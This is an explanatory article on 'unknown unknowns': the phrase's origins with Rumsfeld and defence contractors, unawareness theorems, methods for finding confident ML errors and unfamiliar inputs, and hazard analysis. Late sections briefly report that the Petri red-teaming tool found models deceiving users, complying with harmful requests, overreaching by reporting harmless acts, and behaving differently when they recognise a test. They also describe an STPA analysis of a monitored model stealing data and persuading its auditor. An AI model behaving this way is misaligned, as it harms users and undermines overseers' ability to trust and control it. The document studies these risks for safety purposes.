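# Unknown unknowns: the Rumsfeld matrix and unforeseeable hazards from advanced AI

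## The four categories and where they came from

An unknown unknown is something that matters to a person or group but that they have not thought of. A known unknown is a gap in knowledge that they are aware of. For example, an airline does not know next year's fuel price, but it knows that the price matters. Engineers and contractors on American weapons programmes were already using both terms in the 1960s. Risk analysts and intelligence officials adopted them, as did artificial intelligence researchers more recently, who have used them to mean at least three different things.

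Most people know the phrase "unknown unknowns" from a Pentagon press briefing on 12 February 2002. A reporter, whom Encyclopedia of Invisibility's *Unknown Unknowns* identifies as Jim Miklaszewski of NBC, asked US Secretary of Defense Donald Rumsfeld whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried or was willing to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction. The reporter added that there were reports of no evidence of a direct link. According to the transcript in CNN's *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), Rumsfeld replied that reports that something hadn't happened always interested him. He then named three categories: known knowns, which people know they know; known unknowns, which they know they don't know; and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know". He added that free countries have usually had the most difficulty with the last category.

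The answer did not fit the question very well, and the press corps noticed at once. One reporter asked, "is this an unknown unknown?" Rumsfeld would not say which it was. Near the end, another objected that Miklaszewski had asked whether Rumsfeld knew of any evidence, not about anything unknowable. The objection was a good one, since an Iraqi link to terrorists was at most a known unknown once Miklaszewski had described it in his question. Rumsfeld could fairly have answered, without any third category, that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. He did say so a few minutes later, adding "or vice versa".

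### Earlier uses

In his 2011 memoir, *Known and Unknown*, Rumsfeld writes that he heard "a variant of the phrase" from William Graham, a former NASA administrator, when the two served on a commission on ballistic missile threats in the late 1990s. The commissioners thought some intelligence briefers were treating a lack of information about an activity as a sign that it had not happened, and were therefore underrating other countries' missiles.

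By then the vocabulary was about thirty years old. In 1968 the Aerospace Industries Association, the contractors' trade body, sponsored a study of why weapons kept running late and over budget. According to the OSD Historical Office's official history of Pentagon acquisition, one participant, Hudson Drake of North American Rockwell, argued that a contractor can estimate quite precisely the cost of technical problems he knows about and believes he can solve. He cannot estimate at all the cost of what Drake called "unanticipated unknowns". The history gives the example of the C-5A transport aircraft, for which ordinary steel brakes proved inadequate and engineers had to develop new ones out of beryllium. Every project the association reviewed had needed substantial technical revision after the development contract was signed.

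Drake and his colleagues had a stake in this argument because the Pentagon was pressing for fixed prices and definite specifications, and under a fixed price the contractor pays for surprises. That does not make the argument wrong, but from the beginning the category was useful for deciding who should pay.

Also in 1968, Lieutenant General William Bunker divided the technical problems of complex weapons into "known unknowns" and "unknown unknowns". By August 1969 *Fortune* was using the shorthand "unk-unks" in a headline about Lockheed, the maker of the C-5A. In December 1971 Gilbert Fitzhugh, who had chaired a presidential panel on defence, used the same shorthand before a Senate committee. He testified that engineers can plan for some unknowns from experience, but that surprises always seem to turn up as well, and "one cannot place a price on an unknown". Acquisition Talk's *You can’t place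 a price on an unknown* (2021) reproduces the passage. The term was also common inside NASA, so Graham could plausibly have passed it on.

A popular account instead traces the scheme to the Johari window, a group exercise that the psychologists Joseph Luft and Harrington Ingham devised in 1955. The *Encyclopedia of Invisibility* calls it "arguably the first reference" to the concept, but the evidence for this is thin. In the exercise, a person picks adjectives to describe themselves, the rest of the group picks adjectives for that person, and a grid sorts the adjectives by who chose them. One corner, for whatever neither side sees, resembles an unknown unknown. But the window compares what the self and the group know, and it has no place for a gap that a person is aware of having, whereas Rumsfeld's scheme concerns what one knower knows about their own knowledge.

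The phrase may also be older than the window. Lighter (2011), in *unknown unknowns*, a post to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, reported a snippet containing the phrase that seemed to come from a 1950 social-work journal, five years before the window, but he could not confirm it. The earliest use he could confirm was in a Senate hearing printed in 1969, which again concerned fixed-price contracts. The encyclopedia cites no document connecting the two psychologists with the procurement officials among whom the phrase became common.

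### The fourth cell

Rumsfeld named three categories. Commentators soon pointed out that the pattern leaves room for a fourth, the unknown known, but they defined it differently. In 2004 the philosopher Slavoj Žižek used the term for beliefs and practices that people pretend not to know about, with the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib as his example. Daniel Sarewitz's *Unknown Knowns*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that the social scientist Steve Rayner meant something similar by "uncomfortable knowledge", the things we do not admit that we know. Engineers use the term more innocently. Aerospace America describes unknown knowns as truths or assumptions that exist within an organisation but that nobody there consciously recognises.

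Rumsfeld, too, was inconsistent about what "unknown known" means. In Errol Morris's documentary *The Unknown Known* (2013), he first defines the term as things you think you know but turn out not to, and later as things you know without knowing that you know them. These are nearly opposites, since one is an error and the other is knowledge. Only the later definition fits the grid. It covers knowledge that somebody has, even if only tacitly, but that the decision-maker fails to recognise or use.

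The four categories come from asking whether a person is aware of something and whether they understand it. In each label, the first word refers to awareness and the second to understanding.

| | The student understands it | The student does not understand it |
|---|---|---|
| The student is aware of it | Known known: a type of question that comes up every year and that the student can answer | Known unknown: a type of question that comes up every year and that the student has not learned to answer |
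| The student is not aware of it | Unknown known: a question on a topic the student never revised, but gets right without being able to explain why | Unknown unknown: a hard question on a topic the student has never come across |

Writers often confuse unknown unknowns with related ideas about uncertainty. In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, where people can measure the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they cannot. Decision theorists now usually apply Knight's term to cases where a person can list the possible outcomes but doesn't know their probabilities. These cases are known unknowns, however little the person knows about the probabilities.

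A tail event is a rare event with a very large impact, whether or not anyone foresaw it. One example is "the big one", the great earthquake that Californians expect some day. A black swan is a tail event that most people did not foresee, though some may have. The name comes from the European belief that all swans were white, which lasted until Dutch explorers saw black ones in Australia in 1697. Epidemiologists had warned governments about pandemics for years before COVID-19, so it was a known unknown for epidemiologists but a black swan for the public. An unknown unknown can also have too little impact to be a black swan, as with the C-5A's brakes, which surprised the engineers.

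### Unknown to whom?

In his memoir, Rumsfeld calls the attacks of September 11, 2001 "perhaps the most horrific single unknown unknown America has experienced". The example is not clear-cut, because the attackers knew about the plan and the idea of using an airliner as a weapon had reached parts of the American government. The official commission on the attacks reported in 2004 that a conspirator arrested in Manila in 1995 had spoken of flying a plane into CIA headquarters, and that the air defence command had devised exercises around aircraft used as weapons, though it imagined them arriving from overseas.

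So "America" is too broad a subject. For most citizens, the attack was an unknown unknown. The planners of those exercises knew the general method but not the date, targets or attackers, so for them it was a known unknown. For a senior official whose subordinates held the relevant reports, it was arguably an unknown known. In the exchange that Lighter's post continues, the lexicographer David Barnhart observed that one group may know what another does not. Whether something is an unknown unknown therefore depends on whose knowledge is meant, and a writer who uses the term needs to specify this.

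The remedy depends on whether somebody already knows. If somebody does, it helps to ask around and pass reports upward. i2Insights' *How can we know unknown unknowns?* recommends spending time with people whose knowledge differs from our own, and notes that most of us choose friends who share our blind spots. If nobody knows, asking around will not help much. Rumsfeld also cites the economist Thomas Schelling, who blamed the surprise at Pearl Harbor on a "poverty of expectations". That diagnosis fits a possibility that people could have considered but didn't, which is much more hopeful than one that nobody could have considered.

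### Why decision theory struggles

Standard decision theory begins with a complete list of the ways the world might be, the set of states Ω. The decision-maker gives each state s a probability p(s), works out the consequence f(s) of an act f in that state, attaches a utility u to the consequence, and chooses the act with the highest expected utility:

EU(f) = Σ p(s) · u(f(s)), summing over every s in Ω.

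Under Knight's uncertainty, the states in Ω are known but their probabilities p are not, whereas an unknown unknown is missing from Ω itself. It therefore has no term in the sum, not even one with a low probability. Adding a catch-all state, "something else happens", with a probability of, say, five per cent doesn't solve this, because someone would still have to specify f(s) for that state. Nobody can work out what an act would lead to in circumstances that nobody has described.

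Economists have tried to describe such a person from the outside, and even this is difficult. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) proved in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that the usual framework cannot do it under conditions that look mild. An event E is a set of states. K(E) is the set of states in which the agent knows that E is true, and U(E) is the set in which the agent is unaware of E. The sign ¬ marks the complement, so ¬K(E) is the set of states in which the agent does not know E.

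One of their examples shows the problem. Dr Watson is in a house where either a man has broken in and the dog barks (a), a dog has broken in and the cat howls (b), or nobody has come and the night is silent (c). If Watson hears a noise, he knows which state is true. He learns nothing from silence because he fails to see what it means, so in c he still thinks all three states are possible. In c, then, he does not know {a}, and he does not know that he does not know it. This looks like unawareness of a. Yet if unawareness means lacking knowledge at every such level, the calculation gives U({a}) = {c} and U({c}) = ∅, where ∅ is the empty set. Watson is therefore always aware of {c}, the event that he is unaware of {a}, even though he is supposed to be unaware of that event too when he is unaware of {a}.

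Dekel and colleagues therefore asked for three properties:

- Plausibility: an agent who is unaware of E does not know E, and does not know that they do not know it. In symbols, U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)).
- KU introspection: an agent never knows that they are unaware of a specific event. K(U(E)) = ∅.
- AU introspection: an agent who is unaware of E is also unaware of being unaware of it. U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)).

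Under KU introspection, a person cannot know that they are unaware of a particular thing, because naming it would make them aware of it. This is compatible with Rumsfeld's remark, since a person can still know that they have missed something.

The theorem adds necessitation, an assumption that standard models make. Necessitation is the condition K(Ω) = Ω, meaning that the agent always knows what is true in every state, such as "it will rain or it will not". The assumptions together imply that U(E) = ∅ for every event E, so the agent is never unaware of anything.

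The proof takes a few lines. Start in any state where the agent is unaware of E. By AU introspection the agent is unaware of U(E) as well. Apply plausibility to U(E): the agent does not know that they do not know U(E). But by KU introspection K(U(E)) is empty, so "the agent does not know U(E)" is true in every state, and the event it describes is Ω itself. The agent therefore fails to know Ω. Necessitation rules that out, so no such state exists:

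U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(Ω) = ∅.

Giving up necessitation does not help much if we assume instead that knowledge is monotone, meaning that whoever knows E also knows everything E implies. Every event implies Ω, so an agent who does not know Ω does not know any event. Somebody unaware of one thing would then know nothing. A second theorem weakens the assumption further, requiring only that an agent who is aware of a proposition knows obvious truths about it ("if it rains, it rains"). Even then, an agent unaware of one thing is unaware of everything.

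Dekel and colleagues traced the fault to using the same states as both the analyst's and the agent's description of the world. An agent who has missed something should have a less complete description than the analyst.

Most of the repairs follow this diagnosis. Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2004), in *Interactive Unawareness*, replaced the single set of states with a family of sets, some in a richer vocabulary than others. Their model allows real unawareness while keeping strong properties of knowledge. Others doubt that the theorem supports its title. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)*, distinguished three notions of awareness and argued that standard models may fail for one, but that there is no reason to think they fail for the other two. Rathke (2023), in *On the state-space model of unawareness*, objected that an agent with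 real unawareness violates necessitation anyway, so nobody can use necessitation to refute the model.

That objection reaches only the version that assumes necessitation; the results from monotonicity and from the weaker condition still stand.

Other research concerns how people should revise their beliefs when they discover a possibility they had missed. Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed in 2013 that adding new states should leave the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. If rain was twice as likely as snow before anyone mentioned hail, it stays twice as likely afterwards. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson deny that this holds in general. In their example, somebody sees their partner slip into a friend's house and suspects an affair, then hears that the two might be planning a surprise party. The new possibility makes an affair less likely relative to an innocent friendship,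 so the old ratio should change. Whether or not the rule holds, it applies only after the discovery and doesn't help anyone identify the missing state beforehand.

### Three senses in AI

When AI researchers write "unknown unknown", they may be referring to a gap in people's knowledge or in a machine's. Sometimes they mean a way for AI to cause harm that nobody has thought of. This is the contractors' old sense of the term, applied to AI.

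The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich uses "unknown unknown" for an unmodelled factor, meaning an aspect of the world that is missing from an AI system's model. Ice is an unmodelled factor for a delivery robot whose model doesn't include it, even though the robot's designers know about ice. The gap is in the set of possibilities the system considers (Ω), and people may be able to fill it quickly.

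Attenberg and colleagues, and later Lakkaraju and colleagues, use "unknown unknown" to mean a confident error, a wrong prediction that a model makes with high confidence. Such an error can occur even when the list of possibilities is complete. A classifier that labels a malignant tumour benign with 99 per cent confidence has "malignant" among its options but gives it too little probability, so the unawareness theorem doesn't apply. i2Insights makes a similar distinction for people, between matters we mistakenly think we know about and matters we are unaware of altogether, and calls it probably the most important distinction among unknown unknowns. Engineers can look for confident errors by comparing a model's predictions with the right answers, but they have no right answers to use for hazards that nobody has thought of.

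## Finding the errors a machine-learning model does not flag

In his 2016 presidential address to the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, Thomas Dietterich used Rumsfeld's vocabulary to divide the history of the field into three periods. In the published version, *Steps Toward Robust Artificial Intelligence* (2017), the period of known knowns runs from 1958 to 1984, when programs proved theorems and played chess in worlds that their programmers had described completely. From about 1980 researchers turned to problems such as medical diagnosis, where a program estimates the probability of each disease from a patient's symptoms. Those were known unknowns, because the researchers had chosen the list of diseases in advance. Dietterich believed that the field had since entered a period of unknown unknowns, in which systems would have to cope with factors missing from their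 models.

The obvious answer is to build a complete model. Dietterich rejected it, partly because nobody can list everything that might matter, and partly because a more complex model needs more training data to reach the same error rate. He offered four other ideas:

- Detect that the model is failing before it causes a serious error.
- Use causal models, because causes carry over to new settings better than correlations do. A barometer predicts storms, but not if someone moves the needle by hand.
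- Keep a portfolio of methods. SATzilla, a program that chooses among several solvers for logic problems, solved 92 per cent of a benchmark set within 20 minutes each, while the best single solver managed 80 per cent. It helps that a solver can check its own solution, which a classifier cannot do.
- Enlarge the model, even if it will never be complete. Each addition may bring in an error, which inference can then spread.

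Only detection tells anyone that something is missing. The other ideas make it less likely that a gap will matter.

Dietterich's own group had found detection hard. They trained a vision system to sort stream insects, which biologists count to judge the health of the water, into 54 groups. It did well on test images, but real net samples also contain leaves, twigs and other bugs, and the system could only classify these as one of the 54 groups. They tried rejecting every image on which the classifier had low confidence. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, the system wrongly rejected more than 20 per cent of the familiar insects and wrongly accepted more than 20 per cent of the novel objects.

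They then tried a separate anomaly detector, which screens each input before the classifier gets it. They trained the detector on the letters A and B, then tested it on the whole alphabet. To miss fewer than 5 per cent of the new letters, it had to reject half of the As and Bs.

### Searching for confident errors

The model at least had low confidence in its predictions for some leaves. Confident errors lack that clue, and people are less likely to find them if they follow the usual practice of checking the predictions a model is least sure of.

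Checking at random is slow when the error is rare. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost describe a firm that wants to keep advertisements off web pages containing hate speech. If one page in a thousand is hateful and the model classifies 95 per cent of each kind correctly, a reviewer checking at random would read, on average, 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that the model had passed as harmless. About 1,000 of those pages would be harmless ones that the model had flagged as hateful.

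The researchers paid workers on a crowdsourcing site to submit pages that they expected the model to get wrong. Workers earned up to 50 cents for each error, with more money the more confident the model had been. For hate speech, 27 per cent of the submissions exposed an error, against 9 per cent of the pages in a sample that students checked. For adult content, the figures were 25 and 16 per cent. The comparison somewhat favours the workers, since they could see the model's verdict before deciding whether to submit a page, while the students checked the pages they were given. But the workers also found worse errors. In a quarter of their finds, the model had been 100 per cent confident that the page was harmless, whereas the students mostly found borderline cases. The workers' finds also had enough in common for a second model to learn from them, so they were not just isolated cases.

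*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) automated much of the search for unflagged errors. Its example is a classifier trained on pictures of black dogs and of white and brown cats. Colour perfectly separates the dogs from the cats in the training pictures, so the classifier may rely on colour and ignore noses and whiskers. It would then label a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

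They treat the model as a black box. The searcher gets a label and a confidence score for each input but cannot inspect the model or its training data. A court or hospital that has bought a model from someone else is in the same position. The searcher can also ask an "oracle", in practice a person, for the true labels of a limited number of inputs.

The search begins with a class where false positives are harmful, in this example "cat". It collects every input the model assigned to that class with confidence above a threshold, then groups them by similarity in features and confidence. One group might be white chihuahuas and another white cats.

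The algorithm then has to decide which groups to spend its questions on. This is a "multi-armed bandit" problem, named after a gambler who must divide a limited number of coins between slot machines that have paid out and machines that might pay more. The algorithm first draws one input from each group. After that it draws from whichever group has the highest total of average payoff so far plus a bonus for being little explored. It also gives less weight to a group's old payoffs as the group runs out. The payoff, or utility, of asking about an input x is

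u(x) = 1[o(x) ≠ c] − γ · cost(x),

where o(x) is the true label, c is the class the model chose, and γ is the weight on the cost of asking. The first term is 1 if the model was wrong and 0 if it was right. In the image experiment the cost was 1 and γ was 0.2, so a hit earned 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 and a miss lost 0.2. At those values a group repays the search only if more than one in five of its inputs is an error.

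Lakkaraju and colleagues used four datasets. Two held 10,000 sentences each about films, one for classifying sentiment and the other for classifying subjectivity, and the researchers deleted some subgroups from the training data. A third held 50,000 Amazon reviews, and the model was trained on electronics reviews and tested on book reviews. The fourth held 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs, and the training set included only black dogs and non-black cats. The confidence threshold was 0.65, and the algorithm could request the true labels for 20 per cent of the inputs above it.

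The grouping concentrated the errors in certain groups. Entropy, which measures how evenly the errors spread across the groups, was about 32 to 37 per cent lower than for random groups of the same sizes. The bandit algorithm had the lowest regret, which is the utility lost compared with always drawing from the best group, on three of the four datasets. An existing algorithm did slightly better on the fourth, the Amazon reviews. On the pictures, the full method also beat choosing the inputs least like the training data, even though that strategy requires access to the training data.

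The search works only if confident errors cluster and the available features can describe the clusters. If the data did not record colour, white dogs would not form a group and the search would do no better than guessing. The experiments are weak evidence of clustering because, on three of the datasets, the researchers created the errors by removing whole subgroups. The errors that crowd workers found are better evidence because nobody had planted them.

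The utility formula has a problem of its own. It pays as much for the tenth white chihuahua as for the first brown dog. Bansal and Weld (2018), in *A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns*, objected that finds are not independently valuable in this way. When they ran the best bandit policy on the cats and dogs, most of its first five finds were similar-looking tabbies near a cage. They proposed scoring a whole set of finds instead:

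U = Σ c(x) · max sim(x, q).

The sum runs over every input x in the pool, c(x) is the model's confidence on x, and the maximum picks out the discovered error q most similar to x. Another tabby adds almost nothing to the total, while an error in a new region adds a lot. A search designed for this measure scored 24 to 46 per cent higher on it than the bandit. Bansal and Weld acknowledge that this is unsurprising, since the bandit was pursuing a different goal. Their objection is right for anyone who wants to know where a model fails, but a bank that wants to reverse as many wrong loan decisions as it can would still prefer the simple count.

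### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

These searches find errors after the model has made them. Open-set recognition aims to prevent some of them by letting a classifier label an input as belonging to none of its known classes. It is a form of out-of-distribution detection, the general problem of detecting inputs unlike the training data.

An ordinary image classifier ends with a step called softmax, which turns a score for each class into probabilities that add up to 1. Some class always wins, even if the picture shows nothing the network was trained on. Bendale and Boult, in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, replaced this step with one they call OpenMax:

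1. Take the scores that the trained network produces for each training image it classifies correctly, and average them class by class. The average for hammerhead sharks has a high score for hammerheads and fairly high scores for other sharks and whales.
2. Measure how far each of those images lies from its class average, and fit a statistical curve to the largest distances.
3. For a new image, measure its distance from the averages of its top-scoring classes. The curve converts each distance into a probability that the image does not belong.
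4. Reduce the scores of those classes accordingly, and give the amount removed to an extra class, "unknown".
5. Turn the new scores into probabilities. Reject the image if "unknown" wins or if the winner's probability is too low.

Suppose the scores for baseball, shark and jeep are 8, 2 and 1. Softmax gives baseball a probability of 99.7 per cent. If the distance implies a 90 per cent chance that the image is not a baseball, and we adjust only that class, baseball's score drops to 0.8 and the other 7.2 goes to "unknown". Softmax then gives "unknown" a probability of 99.1 per cent.

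In a test on 80,000 images, OpenMax correctly handled 3,450 more than softmax with the best confidence threshold. It is less reliable when an unfamiliar object resembles a familiar one. An image of a shark species missing from the training data can produce much the same pattern of scores as an image of a species the network was trained on.

Recent benchmarks show the same weakness. A common measure is FPR95, the detector's error rate on one group of inputs when its threshold is set to judge 95 per cent of the other group correctly. Conventions differ on which group is the familiar one. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) includes OpenMax as a baseline, on a network trained on ten classes of small photographs. OpenMax's FPR95 was 23 per cent when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, but 48 per cent when they were similar photographs of other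 things. Newer methods do better, though progress on the hard cases is slow. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an FPR95 4.3 per cent lower than the strongest earlier method's for similar-looking images on one standard dataset.

Dietterich (2024) argues in *AI in Open Worlds* that a network learns the features that separate its training classes and has little reason to learn others. A network that was not trained on elephants may flag one as unfamiliar because the elephant's head fails to activate the features it has learned, not because it detects the trunk and tusks. In Dietterich's terms, the network detects an absence of familiarity rather than novelty. By the same logic, a network trained on elephants would accept an elephant with wings. Dietterich expects models trained on far more data to do better because they have features for most of what people have photographed.

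There is also a mathematical limit. Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), proved that no method can learn to detect every kind of unfamiliar input. Consider a detector h that only accepts or rejects, and let α be the share of unfamiliar inputs it will meet. Its overall error is

R(h) = (1 − α) · R_in(h) + α · R_out(h),

where R_in is its error rate on familiar inputs and R_out its error rate on unfamiliar ones. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs and give no hint of α, so the method must find a rule that is close to the best possible for every α. When α is 0 the best rule accepts everything and makes no errors, so R_in has to be close to zero. When α is close to 1 the best rule rejects everything, so R_out has to be close to zero too. But if some inputs can come from either source, no rule can achieve both.

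Fang and colleagues proved that detection can fail even without such an overlap, and they extended the results to another common performance measure in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024). These results describe worst cases, however. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) showed that detection becomes learnable if a minimum distance separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, although it may be impossible to say in advance how many examples are needed. This fits the benchmarks, where photographs are easier to tell from digits than from other photographs.

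Even a perfect detector of strange inputs would miss the harm that familiar ones can cause. Dietterich gives the example of an automated car that must keep two metres from pedestrians. A pedestrian sees it coming and jumps out of the way, so the car keeps its distance and records no problem. The detector might not flag anything either, because the car, the road and the pedestrian may all be ordinary.

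### Automated red teaming

Lakkaraju and colleagues' search can only find errors among inputs that have already been collected. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, had people write new inputs. They approximated a model with simple rules, for instance that a film review is positive if it contains "best" but not "bad", and asked crowd workers to write a negative review that met the same conditions. A bandit algorithm chose which rule to show them. The method achieved 32 to 69 per cent more utility than Lakkaraju and colleagues' algorithm. Choosing the rules at random worked about as well, which suggests that the gain came mainly from having people write new inputs.

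Language models make confident errors too, and *Illuminating Blind Spots* describes small models as especially prone to them. Red teaming means deliberately probing a system for failures, and with language models it can be automated by having another model write the probes.

Petri, a tool that Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025, works this way. A researcher describes in a few sentences a situation to explore. An "auditor" model then carries out a conversation based on the description with the model under test, playing the user and making up the results of any tools that the tested model calls. A "judge" model scores the transcript on criteria such as deception and flattery of the user, and researchers read the transcripts with the most worrying scores. This is much like the earlier budgeted search, except that the auditor writes the inputs and the judge replaces the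 oracle.

Petri's first trials, on models from several companies, found cases of models deceiving users and complying with harmful requests. Some models, given a role in a fictional organisation, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders even when the supposed wrongdoing was plainly harmless, such as releasing clean water into the sea. A second version, in January 2026, was designed to make the scenarios more realistic, because models may behave better when they recognise a test.

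The judge is a much less reliable substitute for the oracle than it looks. A person can look at a picture and correctly label it as a cat or not, but a judge model applies written criteria, which may leave out a harm. Suppose the criteria cover deception and flattery but not the effect of giving millions of people the same investment advice. Each transcript gets a good score because the advice is honest and sensible, and the harm comes only when everybody acts on it at once. Researchers who start with the worst scores will probably never open these transcripts. A search that concentrates on areas where earlier probes scored badly would do even worse, because it would count each of these conversations as a miss and move on.

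Adding an open-ended criterion for anything else that seems wrong, and having people read a random sample of the transcripts that scored well, might each catch a harm that nobody listed but that a reader would recognise on sight. Both checks would probably miss the investment problem, because no single transcript contains it.

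## Why a list of hazards cannot be proved complete

A judge model's criteria can leave out a harm, and so can any list that people write. Safety engineers begin with hazard identification, in which they list the conditions that could lead to harm so that they can remove or control each one before the system goes into use. If they miss a hazard, nobody designs a safeguard against it.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) reports that no modern aircraft has had an accident because engineers failed to build what the safety requirements specified. The failures came from requirements that did not deal with every hazard. In the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, for example, the designers had not dealt with a fault in a single sensor. The industry knows how to check software against a specification, though the work is slow and expensive. It is much harder to check that the specification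 covers every hazard the aircraft could meet.

There is an argument that nobody can complete that check:

1. To prove that a list of hazards is complete, someone needs a model of the system and its surroundings. A proof has to start from some description of what exists and how it behaves.
2. Every such model leaves things out, and the model alone cannot show that none of them matters.
3. The proof therefore shows that the list covers every hazard in the model, but not every hazard in the world.

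The conclusion is only that nobody can prove a list of hazards complete. A list of a toaster's hazards may well be complete even so.

### What models leave out

Artificial intelligence researchers encountered the second premise when they tried to write down, in logic, what a robot needs to know. For example, the rule that turning the key starts the car holds only if the battery is charged, there is fuel in the tank and nobody has stuffed a potato in the tailpipe. However many conditions the programmer adds, someone can think of another. John McCarthy, a founder of the field, called this the qualification problem. The ramification problem is the similar difficulty of listing everything an action causes. Turning the key starts the engine, but it may also fill a closed garage with carbon monoxide or injure a cat asleep under the bonnet.

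A complete list of hazards would have to solve both problems, because it would need to include every condition under which a safeguard fails and every harmful side effect of a system that works. Logicians did find a way for the robot to act, which is to assume that there is no potato in the tailpipe unless something suggests otherwise. That assumption is sensible for driving to work, but it cannot prove that nothing unusual will happen.

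Enlarging the model until its omissions are harmless does not prove the list complete. Showing that they are harmless requires a model that includes them, and that larger model has omissions of its own.

NASA's Mars Polar Lander, lost in December 1999, is the usual example of a hazard that a list of broken parts would miss. In 2000, a review board at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported the most probable cause. When the lander unfolded its legs, high above the surface, the jolt made their sensors briefly signal a touchdown, and the software stored this false signal. At about 40 metres, the software began using the sensor data, treated the stored signal as a landing and shut down the engines, and the lander fell the rest of the way. The legs, sensors and software had all worked as specified, and the hazard came from how they interacted.

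However, the lander is a poor example of something nobody could have known. Engineers knew that the sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded, and they had intended the software to ignore them, but the software's written requirements did not describe the problem. For the project as a whole, this was an unknown known. Browning (2019), in *Looking in the right places to identify “unknown unknowns” in projects*, thinks that many, perhaps most, of the surprises that derail projects are like this. Investigators often find that somebody on the project had the key information but it never reached the people in charge. The argument from models shows that a list may have gaps, but not that most accidents come from gaps nobody could have filled.

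Engineers can also rule out some harms without listing the causes. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a civil nuclear reactor exploding like a bomb. The core doesn't contain enough fissile material for that, whatever the operators do and whatever breaks. This argument is much stronger than a long list of precautions because it covers causes that nobody has thought of. But it rules out only one harm, which someone had to identify first.

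### What structured methods can do

Safety engineers reasonably reply that a list can be complete relative to a chosen criterion. Ladkin (2016), in *Functional hazard analysis, does it work?*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, found it odd that people call completeness impossible when hazard analysts spend much of their time discussing it. He recommends choosing an explicit criterion, showing that the list meets it, and then asking what the criterion leaves out. In his own method, the analyst first lists every object in the system, with its properties and relations, and then lists every hazard that can be described in those terms.

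Drew Rae objected that this works only if someone can build a complete causal model of the system and keep it accurate. Ladkin replied that, as far as he knew, neither Rae nor another critic had ever tried the method. He added that people had called formal methods impractical for thirty years, while firms had learned to use them to deliver critical software demonstrably free of run-time errors. That success is a good reason to try the method, but it doesn't answer Rae's objection. Whether a program can have a run-time error depends on the program and the machine, which engineers can describe exactly, but they can't describe a motorway or a hospital that way.

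Ladkin describes a case in which the computer scientist Daniel Jackson used formal analysis to show that a worked example in a book by Nancy Leveson, a leading safety researcher, was incomplete. Jan Sanders then applied Ladkin's method and found features that Jackson had missed. A structured method therefore helps find omissions, but it did not make Jackson's analysis complete.

Leveson's method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for failures of control rather than broken parts, so it suits accidents like the lander's. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, tried it on an imagined case from an earlier paper on AI safety. In this case, an AI company lets a model that it does not fully trust write code and run experiments on confidential research, while staff and other models monitor it. The analysis has four steps:

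1. Name the losses that people want to avoid and the hazards that could lead to them. Mylius listed six losses and concentrated on the theft of intellectual property. A hazard in STPA is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst surroundings. Here it was the model sending confidential data outside the company, one of 18 hazards on the list.
2. Draw the control structure: who or what can give commands to whom, and what feedback comes back. The diagram includes the staff, the monitoring models, a human auditor and the software that passes work between them.
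3. For each command, ask whether a hazard could follow if the controller fails to give it, gives it when it is unsafe, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time. For the command to shut the model down, one answer is that staff might give it too late after an attempted theft.
4. Work out why that might happen. Staff might delay because managers want urgent research finished and the security team lacks the authority to insist.

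Mylius also found that the model might persuade the auditor to approve suspicious work, and that a command to clear the model's memory might fail because of a bug, with no check that it had worked. None of these hazards is exotic, but a group asked to brainstorm about a dangerous model will probably discuss what the model can do, and may never consider whether the security team can overrule the head of research.

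This is encouraging, but it does not measure how much STPA adds, because the earlier paper was a sketch that was not meant to be exhaustive, and Mylius did not have a second group brainstorm the same case for comparison. A pilot at Google gives better evidence of practical value. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects, and Google judged that finding them earlier would probably have prevented at least four major incidents.

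Mylius does not claim that STPA is the only systematic method that could have found these problems. The analysis took its threat model as given and left out everything before deployment. It is qualitative, so it depends on expert judgement, and companies in a hurry may find it slow. Mylius recommends a trial on a real system, using details from its developers.

The method also has the same limit as Ladkin's. The analyst asks questions about the commands in the diagram, so they ask none about anything the diagram leaves out. They would find the harm from giving millions of people the same sound investment advice, for example, only if someone had included the market.

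Frontier AI developers could still benefit greatly from more structured methods. When Mylius reviewed their safety frameworks in 2025, the frameworks mentioned workshops and expert discussions but no systematic method. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes several older methods that developers could adapt, along with published catalogues of AI risks, and repeats a warning that such catalogues can seem more complete than they are. Databases of past incidents have a similar problem, because many rely on voluntary reports and so over-represent incidents that attracted attention. The paper lists unknown risks among the problems that existing techniques handle badly.

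### Allowing for what the list misses

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), is a standard for driver assistance and automated driving that accounts for scenarios missing from the developers' list. It covers cases where nothing has broken but the system still behaves dangerously, for instance because its sensors misread a scene. The standard divides driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether they are known to the developers and whether they are hazardous (Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann, *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic*, 2024). Developers must evaluate the known hazardous scenarios directly, and they use statistical testing to argue that the remaining risk from unknown ones is low enough.

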